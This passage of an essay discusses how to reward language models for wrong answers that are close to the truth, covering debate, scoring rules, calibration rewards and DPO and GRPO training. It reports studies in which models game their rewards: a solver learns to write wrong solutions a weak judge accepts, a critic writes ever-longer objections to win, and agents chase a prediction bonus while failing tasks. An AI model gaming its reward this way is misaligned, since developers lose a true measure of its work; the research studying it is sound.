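This improved the final model in all nine tested combinations of model, rectifier and question set. In one, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 competition problems, reached 56.1% accuracy with majority rewards, 59.4% with the rectifier and 64.6% with rewards based on the true answers. On one set of responses, the rectifier's special training cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%.

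The method still needs some questions with known answers, and all the tests were in mathematics. When the rectifier finds no correct answer, it discards the comparison instead of ranking the wrong answers. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid rewarding falsehoods, but it leaves open whether a judge could have found the less wrong answer. The method's scores from 0 to 9 can't simply be used to rank wrong answers, because Shen and colleagues describe the scores as learned ratings, not calibrated probabilities.

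### Debate between two models

Another way to improve a judge's probabilities is to let two models argue. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 for cases where the judge knows less than the models. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the debater with the true answer would usually win.

In most experiments, one of the competing answers is true. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled human debaters argued about short stories that the judge had not read, with one defending the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

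Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used the same arrangement with AI debaters. Each debate concerned one true and one false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and about half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, while hearing from a single expert didn't help. AI judges had mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

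The human judges' confidence was informative but too high to use directly as a probability. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates, after telling some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones switched to the correct answer 27.8% of the time. So adding judges who think alike seems to have the same weakness as adding samples from one model.

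Two other designs don't require anyone to defend a correct answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), a model solves a mathematics problem, and then the same model, acting as a critic, comments on the solution. A weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

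Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In Niiniluoto's terms, estimated progress continued after real progress had stopped. With a critic, peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and accuracy stayed high much longer. Rewards based on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic made up about 45% of the difference. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's objections, because without a limit it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words worked.

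A solution that wins six of the eight votes gets a reward of 0.75. This reward measures how often the judge thought the answer was exactly right, not how close the answer is to the truth. If every solution to a problem is wrong, the one with the most votes is the one the judge most often mistook for correct. It may be the closest, just as more people would believe that the solar system has nine planets than nine billion, but it may also be a badly wrong answer with a well-written argument behind it.

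Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Both debaters can therefore be wrong, and the critic can expose a false answer without having a true one to offer. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge on programming and visual logic puzzles. They again compared the results with those of a judge who heard only from the model that proposed the answer.

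In three of the five pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. One judge checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But before relying on a critic, developers can measure whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks its objections.

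None of these four studies had a judge decide which of two false answers is closer to the truth, and there seems to be little or no published evidence on debates of that kind. The usual argument for debate doesn't directly apply to them. If one model defends "nine planets" and the other "nine billion", each can refute the other, and a judge who looks only for a successful refutation will declare a draw.

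Developers could have models debate which answer is closer to the truth. Once the developers have fixed a distance measure, "nine is closer than nine billion" is true and the opposite claim is false. A different model could defend each claim, so one side would again be right. The debaters would have to argue about where the truth probably lies instead of only attacking each other's answer. It is unknown whether weaker judges would follow such arguments.

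### When people can reject both answers

Human comparisons of AI answers often include pairs in which neither answer is any good, but many annotation forms don't record which was less bad. *Aya Model* (2024), for example, instructs annotators to select "Both bad" if neither answer fulfils the task.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, has a similar button, "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad". In their account, a voter presses this button when even the better answer falls below the voter's threshold for an acceptable one, so the vote does not record which answer was better.

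Voters' threshold for calling both answers bad also moved. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Chen and colleagues found the same trend within individual voters, and differences in the prompts did not explain it. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share of the wins stayed flat.

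The relative judgements were more stable, which is some reason to ask judges which answer is better instead of whether either is good enough. But the stable results come from votes in which someone picked a winner, so they don't show that people reliably rank answers they consider unacceptable. People also voted on overall quality, so they may have rejected two true answers because they were unhelpful, or preferred a false answer because it was better written.

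The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner rather than ties. So voters in 2023 were ranking some kinds of answers that voters in 2024 rejected. People can evidently prefer one of two answers that others would consider unacceptable, but without the true answers, nobody can tell from these votes whether the preferred ones were closer to the truth. Yao and colleagues tested AI judges directly on pairs of wrong answers, but such tests are rare.

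One prompt for AI judges in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) offers five verdicts, ranging from one answer being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better. It forbids the judge to say that both or neither are good. The judge can still rank two wrong answers, but a developer who reads that one answer is significantly better can't tell whether the judge thought it was correct.

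Asking the judge two separate questions would avoid both problems. The first would be whether either answer is correct, and the second would be which is closer to the truth, with "can't tell" as an option. Developers could then decide whether to train on pairs in which both answers are wrong, and could compare a sample of the judge's choices with those of experts before doing so.

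## Rewarding closeness and honest confidence together

A model that gives a single number cannot show how sure it is, and a reward based on squared distance can teach it to give a number to which it assigns no probability. Developers could instead ask the model for its probabilities and score those. They would want a score that gives the model no incentive to misreport them and penalises probability on "nine planets" less than probability on "nine billion". In 2019 Graham Oddie proved that a large class of scores can't meet both requirements, on one natural reading of the second.

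### Scores that make honesty pay

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the truth into a penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating.

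Squaring the gap removes the incentive, because the expected penalty is then 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.3 for saying 100%. In general, someone whose real probability is p and who reports q expects a penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

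The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a question with several complete answers, the plain version adds up the squared gaps for all of them. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave the true answer, and its penalty is −ln(p).

Neither rule depends on how far a wrong answer is from the truth. Someone who is certain that there are nine planets has a gap of 1 for "eight" and a gap of 1 for "nine", so the plain Brier score is 2. Someone who is certain that there are nine billion also scores 2. The logarithmic score gives both an infinite penalty.

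The same thing happens with less extreme beliefs. In an example from Mărginean, Bob is 30, and two people each give that age a probability of 0.4. The first gives 0.2 each to 29 and 31 and 0.1 each to 28 and 32, while the second swaps these probabilities. The plain Brier score is 0.46 for both, although the first person puts more probability on ages close to 30.

The philosopher James Joyce suspected that scoring all of a person's beliefs would reward closeness automatically. Someone who is sure that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse is slightly wrong, because the moon and the other planets disturb it, but will believe more truths than someone who is sure that it is a circle. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie tests this on the weather question with only heat and rain, which has 15 possible answers, from "hot and rainy" to "any weather at all". If the day is hot and rainy, someone certain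 of "hot and dry" is wrong about 8 of them, and so is someone certain of "cold and dry", because every false complete answer has the same number of true consequences and the same number of false ones. With equal weights, both people have an inaccuracy of 8/15.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had suggested giving some statements more weight than others. If only "hot", "rainy" and their denials count, certainty in "hot and dry" gets a penalty of 1/2 and certainty in "cold and dry" gets a penalty of 1, which is the right order. The score also stays proper, because an honest report minimises the expected penalty on each statement separately. Weights can therefore fix the ranking of people who are certain, but Oddie's theorem is about people who are uncertain.

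### Oddie's theorem

Suppose a person spreads their belief over several possible states of the weather. Oddie's weak proximity principle holds that moving all of that belief to the one closest to the truth never makes the person less accurate. This sounds hard to deny, since the move shifts probability from worse answers to the best one available.

The equal-weight Brier score violates this requirement. On a hot and rainy day, belief spread evenly over the three false states puts a one-third probability on "cold and dry", which is wrong about both temperature and rain. Moving all the belief to "hot and dry" should not increase inaccuracy, but the inaccuracy rises from 16/45 to 24/45. The spread-out belief is completely wrong about only two of the 15 answers and partly wrong about 12. Squaring makes the partial errors small (six of 4/9 and six of 1/9), so the total is 16/3, or 16/45 after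 dividing by 15.

Oddie proves that other proper scores fail too, under these assumptions:

- The penalty for a statement falls as its stated probability approaches its truth value, and runs from 0 to 1.
- Giving a truth probability p costs as much as giving a falsehood probability 1 − p.
- The total is a weighted sum of the penalties for individual statements. No weight is negative, and "any weather at all" doesn't have all the weight.
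- The weights respect distance in one of two ways. Either they are the same whatever the truth is, and equal for statements with the same pattern of distances, or they depend on the truth, and statements closer to it get more weight.

Let i be the penalty for giving a statement a probability of 50%. Someone who is 50% confident expects a penalty of i for saying so and 1/2 for saying 0%. Propriety therefore means that i can't exceed 1/2, and the first assumption rules out exactly 1/2.

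One person is certain of "hot and dry". Another splits their belief evenly between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", which are equally close to the truth. The two people's penalties differ only on the following statements.

| Pair of statements | Penalties if certain of "hot and dry" | Penalties if split |
|---|---|---|
| Hot; rainy | 0 and 1 | i and i |
| Cold; dry | 0 and 1 | i and i |
| Hot and dry; cold and rainy | 1 and 0 | i and i |
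| Hot or dry; cold or rainy | 0 and 1 | i and i |

The two statements in each pair have equal weights. On each pair, the certain person's penalties add up to 1 and the other person's to 2i, which is less than 1. The certain person therefore scores worse unless all four pairs have zero weight. But under weak proximity, the certain person cannot score worse, so the weights must all be zero.

If the weights don't depend on the truth, all four complete answers have the same weight, as do their four denials, so these weights are zero as well. Only "hot exactly when rainy" and its denial can then distinguish one belief from another. Someone certain of "hot and dry" is completely wrong about both. Someone who splits their belief between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" is half right about both and scores better, which weak proximity again forbids.

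If the weights do depend on the truth, we use a second principle, that replacing an allowed state with one closer to the truth always improves an answer. "Hot" is closer to the truth than "dry", so it must have more weight. But we have just shown that "hot" has zero weight, so this is also a contradiction.

Dropping the upper limit on penalties doesn't help much. Under a logarithmic score, certainty in any false state normally gets an infinite penalty, so certainty in the false state nearest the truth scores no better than certainty in the furthest. Oddie leaves open whether a score that isn't a weighted sum could escape the theorem, though he is not hopeful.

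### Is certainty in a near miss really better?

The theorem matters only if we accept weak proximity, which Dunn (2018) rejects in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*. Dunn points out that accuracy involves giving low probability to falsehoods as well as high probability to truths. A forecaster who moves from an even spread over three false states to certainty in one of them gives the true state zero probability both before and after, but has "overcommitted to a specific, false, hypothesis" by giving it the highest possible probability.

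Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, uses a simpler case to isolate the disagreement. Suppose there are between one and five planets, and the truth is three. One person is certain of four, and another gives two and four a probability of one half each. Both put all their belief one planet away from the truth. Weak proximity implies that the second person can't be more accurate. Schoenfield replies that this follows only if accuracy depends solely on closeness and the probability of the true answer. A score may also favour belief that is more evenly spread over falsehoods.

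Betting gives a practical reason to favour it. Suppose a person may have to bet on false statements at prices we can't predict, with all prices between 0 and 1 equally likely. If they give a falsehood probability x, they will buy the bet whenever it costs less than x, and will lose x²/2 on average. Someone certain of one falsehood therefore loses 0.5 on average, while someone who gives each of two falsehoods a probability of one half loses 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

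Schoenfield then shows that a proper score can take distance from the truth into account, by applying the Brier score only to statements of the form "there are at most m planets". Forecasters call the result the ranked probability score. If there are three planets, "at most 1" and "at most 2" are false, and "at most 3" and "at most 4" are true. Someone certain there are four is wrong only about "at most 3". Someone certain there are five is also wrong about "at most 4". The table gives the probability each belief assigns to the four statements, and the resulting penalties.

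| Belief (truth: 3) | At most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 | Ranked probability score | Plain Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Certain of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 on 1, 0.4 on 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
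| 0.6 on 1, 0.4 on 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.52 |

A person who is certain of an answer gets a penalty equal to its distance from the truth. Since there are eight planets, the penalty is 1 for being certain there are nine and 8,999,999,992 for being certain there are nine billion. The two people who guessed Bob's age also get different penalties, 0.20 for the first and 0.26 for the second. Schoenfield proves that two beliefs always get different penalties when they differ only by swapping probabilities between answers on the same side of the truth.

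The last two rows of the table show what can go wrong when the false answers are on opposite sides of the truth. Moving a probability of 0.4 from two planets to five moves it further from the truth, but the penalty falls from 1.36 to 1.04 because the person is no longer certain of the falsehood "at most 2". Half on one and half on five also scores the same as certainty in four, although one and five are each two planets off and four is only one off. Schoenfield's general result, that belief nearer the truth always scores better, therefore has to hold fixed both the probability of the true answer and how evenly a person spreads belief over the false statements that count.

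Another way to calculate the ranked probability score makes the trade-off easier to see. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) gives a version of the formula for a set of sampled answers, and the same idea works for stated probabilities. The penalty is the average distance of an answer from the truth, minus half the average distance between two answers drawn independently. The first part rewards closeness and the second rewards spread. For "half on 2, half on 4", both averages are 1, so the penalty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

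Without the second part, the score would be the average distance alone. Schoenfield shows that this score, which uses plain gaps instead of squared ones, always favours belief placed nearer the truth when the probability of the true answer is fixed. But it isn't proper. If a model gives 1, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its expected penalty is 3.3 for reporting them honestly and 2.7 for claiming to be certain of 7, the best single guess. Under the ranked probability score, the expected penalty for honesty falls to 1.65, while the penalty for claiming certainty stays at 2.7. Even reporting all three answers as equally likely has an expected penalty of only about 1.68.

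I think Dunn and Schoenfield are right to reject Oddie's condition, at least for training. Users learn more about what a model knows when it splits its confidence between seven and nine planets than when it is certain of nine. But developers who adopt the ranked probability score have to accept that a widely spread belief will sometimes score better than a confident answer that is only slightly wrong.

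They also have to choose which statements count, so they face Miller's problem about changes of description again. Dunn would let the choice depend on people's interests. Schoenfield gives the example of a host who expects about fifteen guests. If the host is counting chairs, fourteen is closer to fifteen than thirteen is. If the guests have to pair up for a game, thirteen is closer because it is odd, like fifteen.

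### Setting the weights after the truth is known

Mărginean offers a different defence of the attempt to combine closeness and probability. He scores only the complete answers, as the plain Brier score does, and sets their weights once the truth is known. On a hot and rainy day, he gives weight to "hot and rainy" and "cold and dry", and none to the two answers that contain one mistake. This blocks Oddie's proof, which needs weights for statements such as "hot" and "hot or dry". His method also ranks certainty in "hot and dry" above certainty in "cold and dry".

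Mărginean says that certainty in "hot and dry" should also score better than an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". With his weights the two tie, because probability on either state adds no penalty beyond the one for not putting it on the true state.

A more serious problem is that the score is no longer proper. Oddie had warned that weights that depend on the truth don't guarantee propriety. Suppose the two weights are one half each, and a forecaster gives "hot and rainy" a probability of 1/2, and "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" 1/4 each. Reporting these numbers has an expected penalty of about 0.219, while reporting 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 reduces it to about 0.208. A model trained on this score would learn to overstate its confidence in the most likely answer.

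Mărginean uses weights of this kind because he thinks it is unclear how fixed weights could reflect closeness to a truth that nobody knows yet. The ranked probability score does this for ordered answers by giving every "at most" statement the same fixed weight. His approach is more flexible, because he can choose weights to produce almost any ranking he wants. That may suit someone judging a finished forecast, but forecasters who know the rule in advance will change their reports, and training in effect teaches them the rule.

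### Training models to report their confidence

Most recent training with proper scores asks the model for one answer and its confidence that the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and being honest about its chances.

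Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier part with the logarithmic score doesn't work, because the logarithmic penalties are too large. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of about −0.31, which is worse than the absurd answer's reward of 0.

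Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. The error was 0.37 with a binary reward and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy.

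The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those in the HotpotQA training, the calibration error was 0.46 with the binary reward and 0.21 with the new one, compared with 0.40 before training. So the binary reward made the model's confidence less reliable, and the new one made it more reliable, though still not good. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

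None of this measures how far a wrong answer is from the truth. At 20% confidence, "nine planets" and "nine billion planets" both get a reward of −0.04. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also uses a Brier reward, but skips the common step of rescaling rewards within each group of answers, because rescaling can turn tiny differences in confidence into large updates.

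*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a related reward for models that choose from a fixed list of options. The model draws an option and receives c minus the probability it gave that option, where c is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this pushes the model toward a better Brier score. But the penalty for a wrong option is larger when the model gave it a higher probability, so "nine planets" would usually lose more than "nine billion".

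Developers might add distance by letting c take values between 0 and 1, with q as the model's estimate of its own closeness. The guarantee that Damani and colleagues proved would then no longer hold. The best q is now the expected closeness, and the expected reward is the expected closeness minus its variance, so the reward favors answers whose closeness is predictable. With the earlier probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for 1, 7 and 8, and closeness defined as 1 minus a tenth of the distance, answering 7 has an expected closeness of 0.73, against 0.69 for 5. But the expected reward is about 0.66 for 7 and 0.68 for 5, so the model learns to answer 5 even though it assigns 5 no chance of being correct. Cutting the weight of the confidence part to a third gives 7 the higher expected reward in this example, but I see no reason to think a third would be right in general.

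### Training on the whole distribution

The ranked probability score avoids this problem, but it needs a probability for every possible answer, and Damani and colleagues point out that listing and scoring them all is usually impractical for a language model. Doing so is easier when the answers are numbers or grades. *Chinese-Jev* (2026) trains a model to choose among given options, using a reward that combines two proper scores that don't depend on distance. When the options are ordered scores, it also subtracts the ranked probability score, so a near miss loses less reward than a distant one.

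*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to numbers that a model writes digit by digit. If every number has four digits, the probability of "at most 0999" is the probability that the first digit is 0. Other limits take a few more steps, but none requires listing all the numbers below it. Yan and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, which multiplies each squared gap by the spacing between neighbouring values. There are 9,999 possible limits, so they score two chosen at random for each training example.

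They compared this with ordinary training, which uses the logarithmic score and so ignores distance. In an artificial task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to learn from 8,000 examples how the probabilities of different numbers depended on an input. Ordinary training did slightly better on the continuous ranked probability score itself, at 0.2165 against 0.2197 (lower is better).

That result is less odd given that both scores are strictly proper, so a model that could learn the true probabilities exactly would learn the same ones with either score. Ordinary training also uses every digit of every example, while the other method used only two limits at a time. The choice of score matters when a model can't learn the true probabilities and has to make some errors to avoid others. This experiment covered only one simple task, so we can't infer from it how much the choice matters on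 questions that the model mostly gets wrong.

When a model reasons at length before it answers, developers usually can't read its probabilities directly and have to draw several answers instead. Rewarding each answer only by its own distance from the truth brings back the improper score and teaches the model to give the same safe number every time. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) therefore bases each answer's reward on the whole set of answers drawn. Suppose the truth is eight and the model has answered "nine" three times. The formula with average distances gives this set a penalty of 1. If one of the answers had been "seven", the average distance from the truth would still be 1, but the average distance between pairs of answers would be 4/3, and subtracting half of that would reduce the penalty to 1/3. The model would be rewarded for expressing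 uncertainty even though all three answers were wrong.

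## How a ranking of wrong answers changes the model

A closeness score affects a model only through the rule that turns scores into changes in each answer's probability. One common rule works on pairs of answers and another on larger groups. Both compare answers only with each other, so they can favour an answer without evidence that it is correct.

### Training on pairs

Suppose a judge has marked "nine planets" as chosen and "nine billion planets" as rejected. To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden reward r and uses the rewards to predict the judge's choices:

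P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. If "nine" has a reward of 1 and "nine billion" has 0, the judge should prefer "nine" 73% of the time. Rewards of −99 and −100 also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

In the older recipe, developers fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the policy to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. They began with the usual aim of such training, a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy that does best by this standard is

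π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Z is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training tries to make as small as possible:

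loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Each update makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one, and the change is larger if the model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

This formula doesn't include a judge's opinion that both answers are wrong. Subtracting 10 from the reward of every answer to the question would not add it, because the subtraction cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the rewards for a question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the older recipe has the same limitation. Subtracting 10 from only the wrong answers would change the best policy, but a comparison of two wrong answers can't reveal that difference because it includes no correct answer.

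Ranked pairs also omit the size of the gap between the two answers. The loss treats a pair that prefers "nine" to "ten" the same as one that prefers "nine" to "nine billion". Developers who have measured each answer's distance from the truth keep only the order when they turn those distances into pairs.

The loss also doesn't determine what happens to the correct answer. The table shows a starting model and two possible results of training it to prefer "nine" to "nine billion".

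| Answer | Starting model | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Nine | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Nine billion | 40% | 20% | 10% |

In both results "nine" is three times as likely as "nine billion", so the DPO loss is identical. But the model has shifted to a plausible falsehood in one result and mostly to the true answer in result B, where "nine" has become less likely although it was the chosen answer.

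If the model stored a separate adjustable number for each answer, training on this pair would raise the number for "nine", lower the one for "nine billion" by the same amount, and leave the one for "eight" unchanged. By the time "nine" was three times as likely as "nine billion", the probability of "eight" would have fallen from 20% to about 18%. Real models use the same parameters for many answers, so the probability of "eight" could also rise, and it takes an experiment like that of Yao and colleagues to determine whether it does.

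### Training on groups

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works with numerical rewards instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, describes the procedure. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that paper's experiments), and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

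advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a lot of computation.

With a binary reward, the advantages depend only on p, the share of answers in the group that are correct. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the formulas as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an incorrect one. Training therefore raises the probability of a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each.

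With binary rewards, if all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update under such rewards is the group's standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between its correct and incorrect answers. The multiplier is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when its answers are all correct or all wrong.

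Groups in which every answer is wrong are common on hard questions. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Almost 45% of groups of 16 answers were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. The model learned nothing from those answers, though generating them took computing time.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two training methods and finds that the share of problems with only wrong answers correlates with performance at −0.86. A weaker model will get only wrong answers on more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that these problems hold a model back.

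### A tenth of a point counts as much as a correct answer

A graded reward lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, because some wrong answers score higher than others. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and the judge gives one of them 0.1 for being slightly closer to the truth and the others 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0433. The best answer's advantage is 0.075/0.0433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.025/0.0433, or about −0.58.

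| Rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 and three times −0.58 | 0.75 and three times −0.25 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 and three times −0.58 | 0.075 and three times −0.025 |
| 0.001, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 and three times −0.58 | 0.00075 and three times −0.00025 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO reinforces the slightly less wrong one as strongly as it would have reinforced a correct one. Giving wrong answers less credit doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the reduction unless the differences between rewards are almost zero. If a developer scales partial credit down to at most 0.1 to keep it from competing with correct answers, the change has no effect in groups without a correct answer.

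*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that learned to predict their surroundings almost perfectly while failing their tasks. The agents attempted simulated household tasks and received 10 points for success, none for failure, and a small bonus at each step if their predictions of the next observation had become more accurate. When all the attempts in a group failed, the bonus accounted for most of the differences in their rewards. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 at all three weights, with no trend, and the final success rate was never above 1%.

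Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without a bonus, which is strong evidence that the division caused the drop. The setting exaggerates the effect, though, because Wang's software compared up to 200 individual steps at a time, which allows much larger advantages than a group of four answers does. An agent can also learn to predict its surroundings without getting closer to finishing a task, whereas a good closeness score would at least measure the answer itself.

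Dividing by each group's standard deviation does less damage in other settings. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items, with a reward based on how many people had named them. Under GRPO, an item that one person in 40 named can earn the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One GRPO run diverged, but another with a different model and a length control trained normally. The division even improved the second model's results. The paper therefore treats the fortyfold exaggeration as a worst case.

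The division also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If four answers are equally wrong but the judge's scores differ by chance, one of them will still get a large positive advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers when rewards were graded and noisy, and made little difference when rewards were rare but reliable. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also dropped the division when they trained models on graded scores for writing and following instructions.

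Dropping the division makes these mistaken updates smaller, but it doesn't correct their direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that an answer's advantage has the right sign when its true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average. The formula assumes the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. In a group of four, the chance is about 88% if the judge's typical error is as large as the true spread in quality, 72% if it is twice as large, and 55% if it is ten times as large. A group of wrong answers that are about equally far from the truth has very little true spread, so the judge's ranking of them may be hardly better than a coin toss.

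### Should a wrong answer ever get a positive advantage?

The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero. So if all the answers are wrong but their rewards differ, at least one wrong answer gets a positive advantage, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that this should never happen when correctness is objective and the graded scores are only rough, because training would reinforce a wrong answer just for scoring higher than other wrong answers.

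Researchers trained models to compare two solutions to a problem and say how likely each was to be correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for favouring the correct solution and −1 or −2 for failing to do so, with −2 for confident mistakes. In one example, a model favoured the wrong solution and received −1. The mean reward for its group of answers was −1.125, as it would be if seven of eight answers scored −1 and one scored −2. The wrong answer's reward minus the group's mean gave it a positive advantage of −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all answers were failures with a positive advantage.

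Their remedy changes the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward:

baseline = the larger of the group mean and the correctness threshold

The threshold is the lowest reward that an acceptable answer can get, which was 0 in the experiment. The answer in the example then has an advantage of −1 − 0 = −1. Once a group's mean reward rises above the threshold, the method works like GRPO without the division, and correct answers are compared with one another.

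The table compares the two methods. Average accuracy is over 16 attempts per problem, and the last two columns give the share of problems with at least one correct answer in those 16 attempts.

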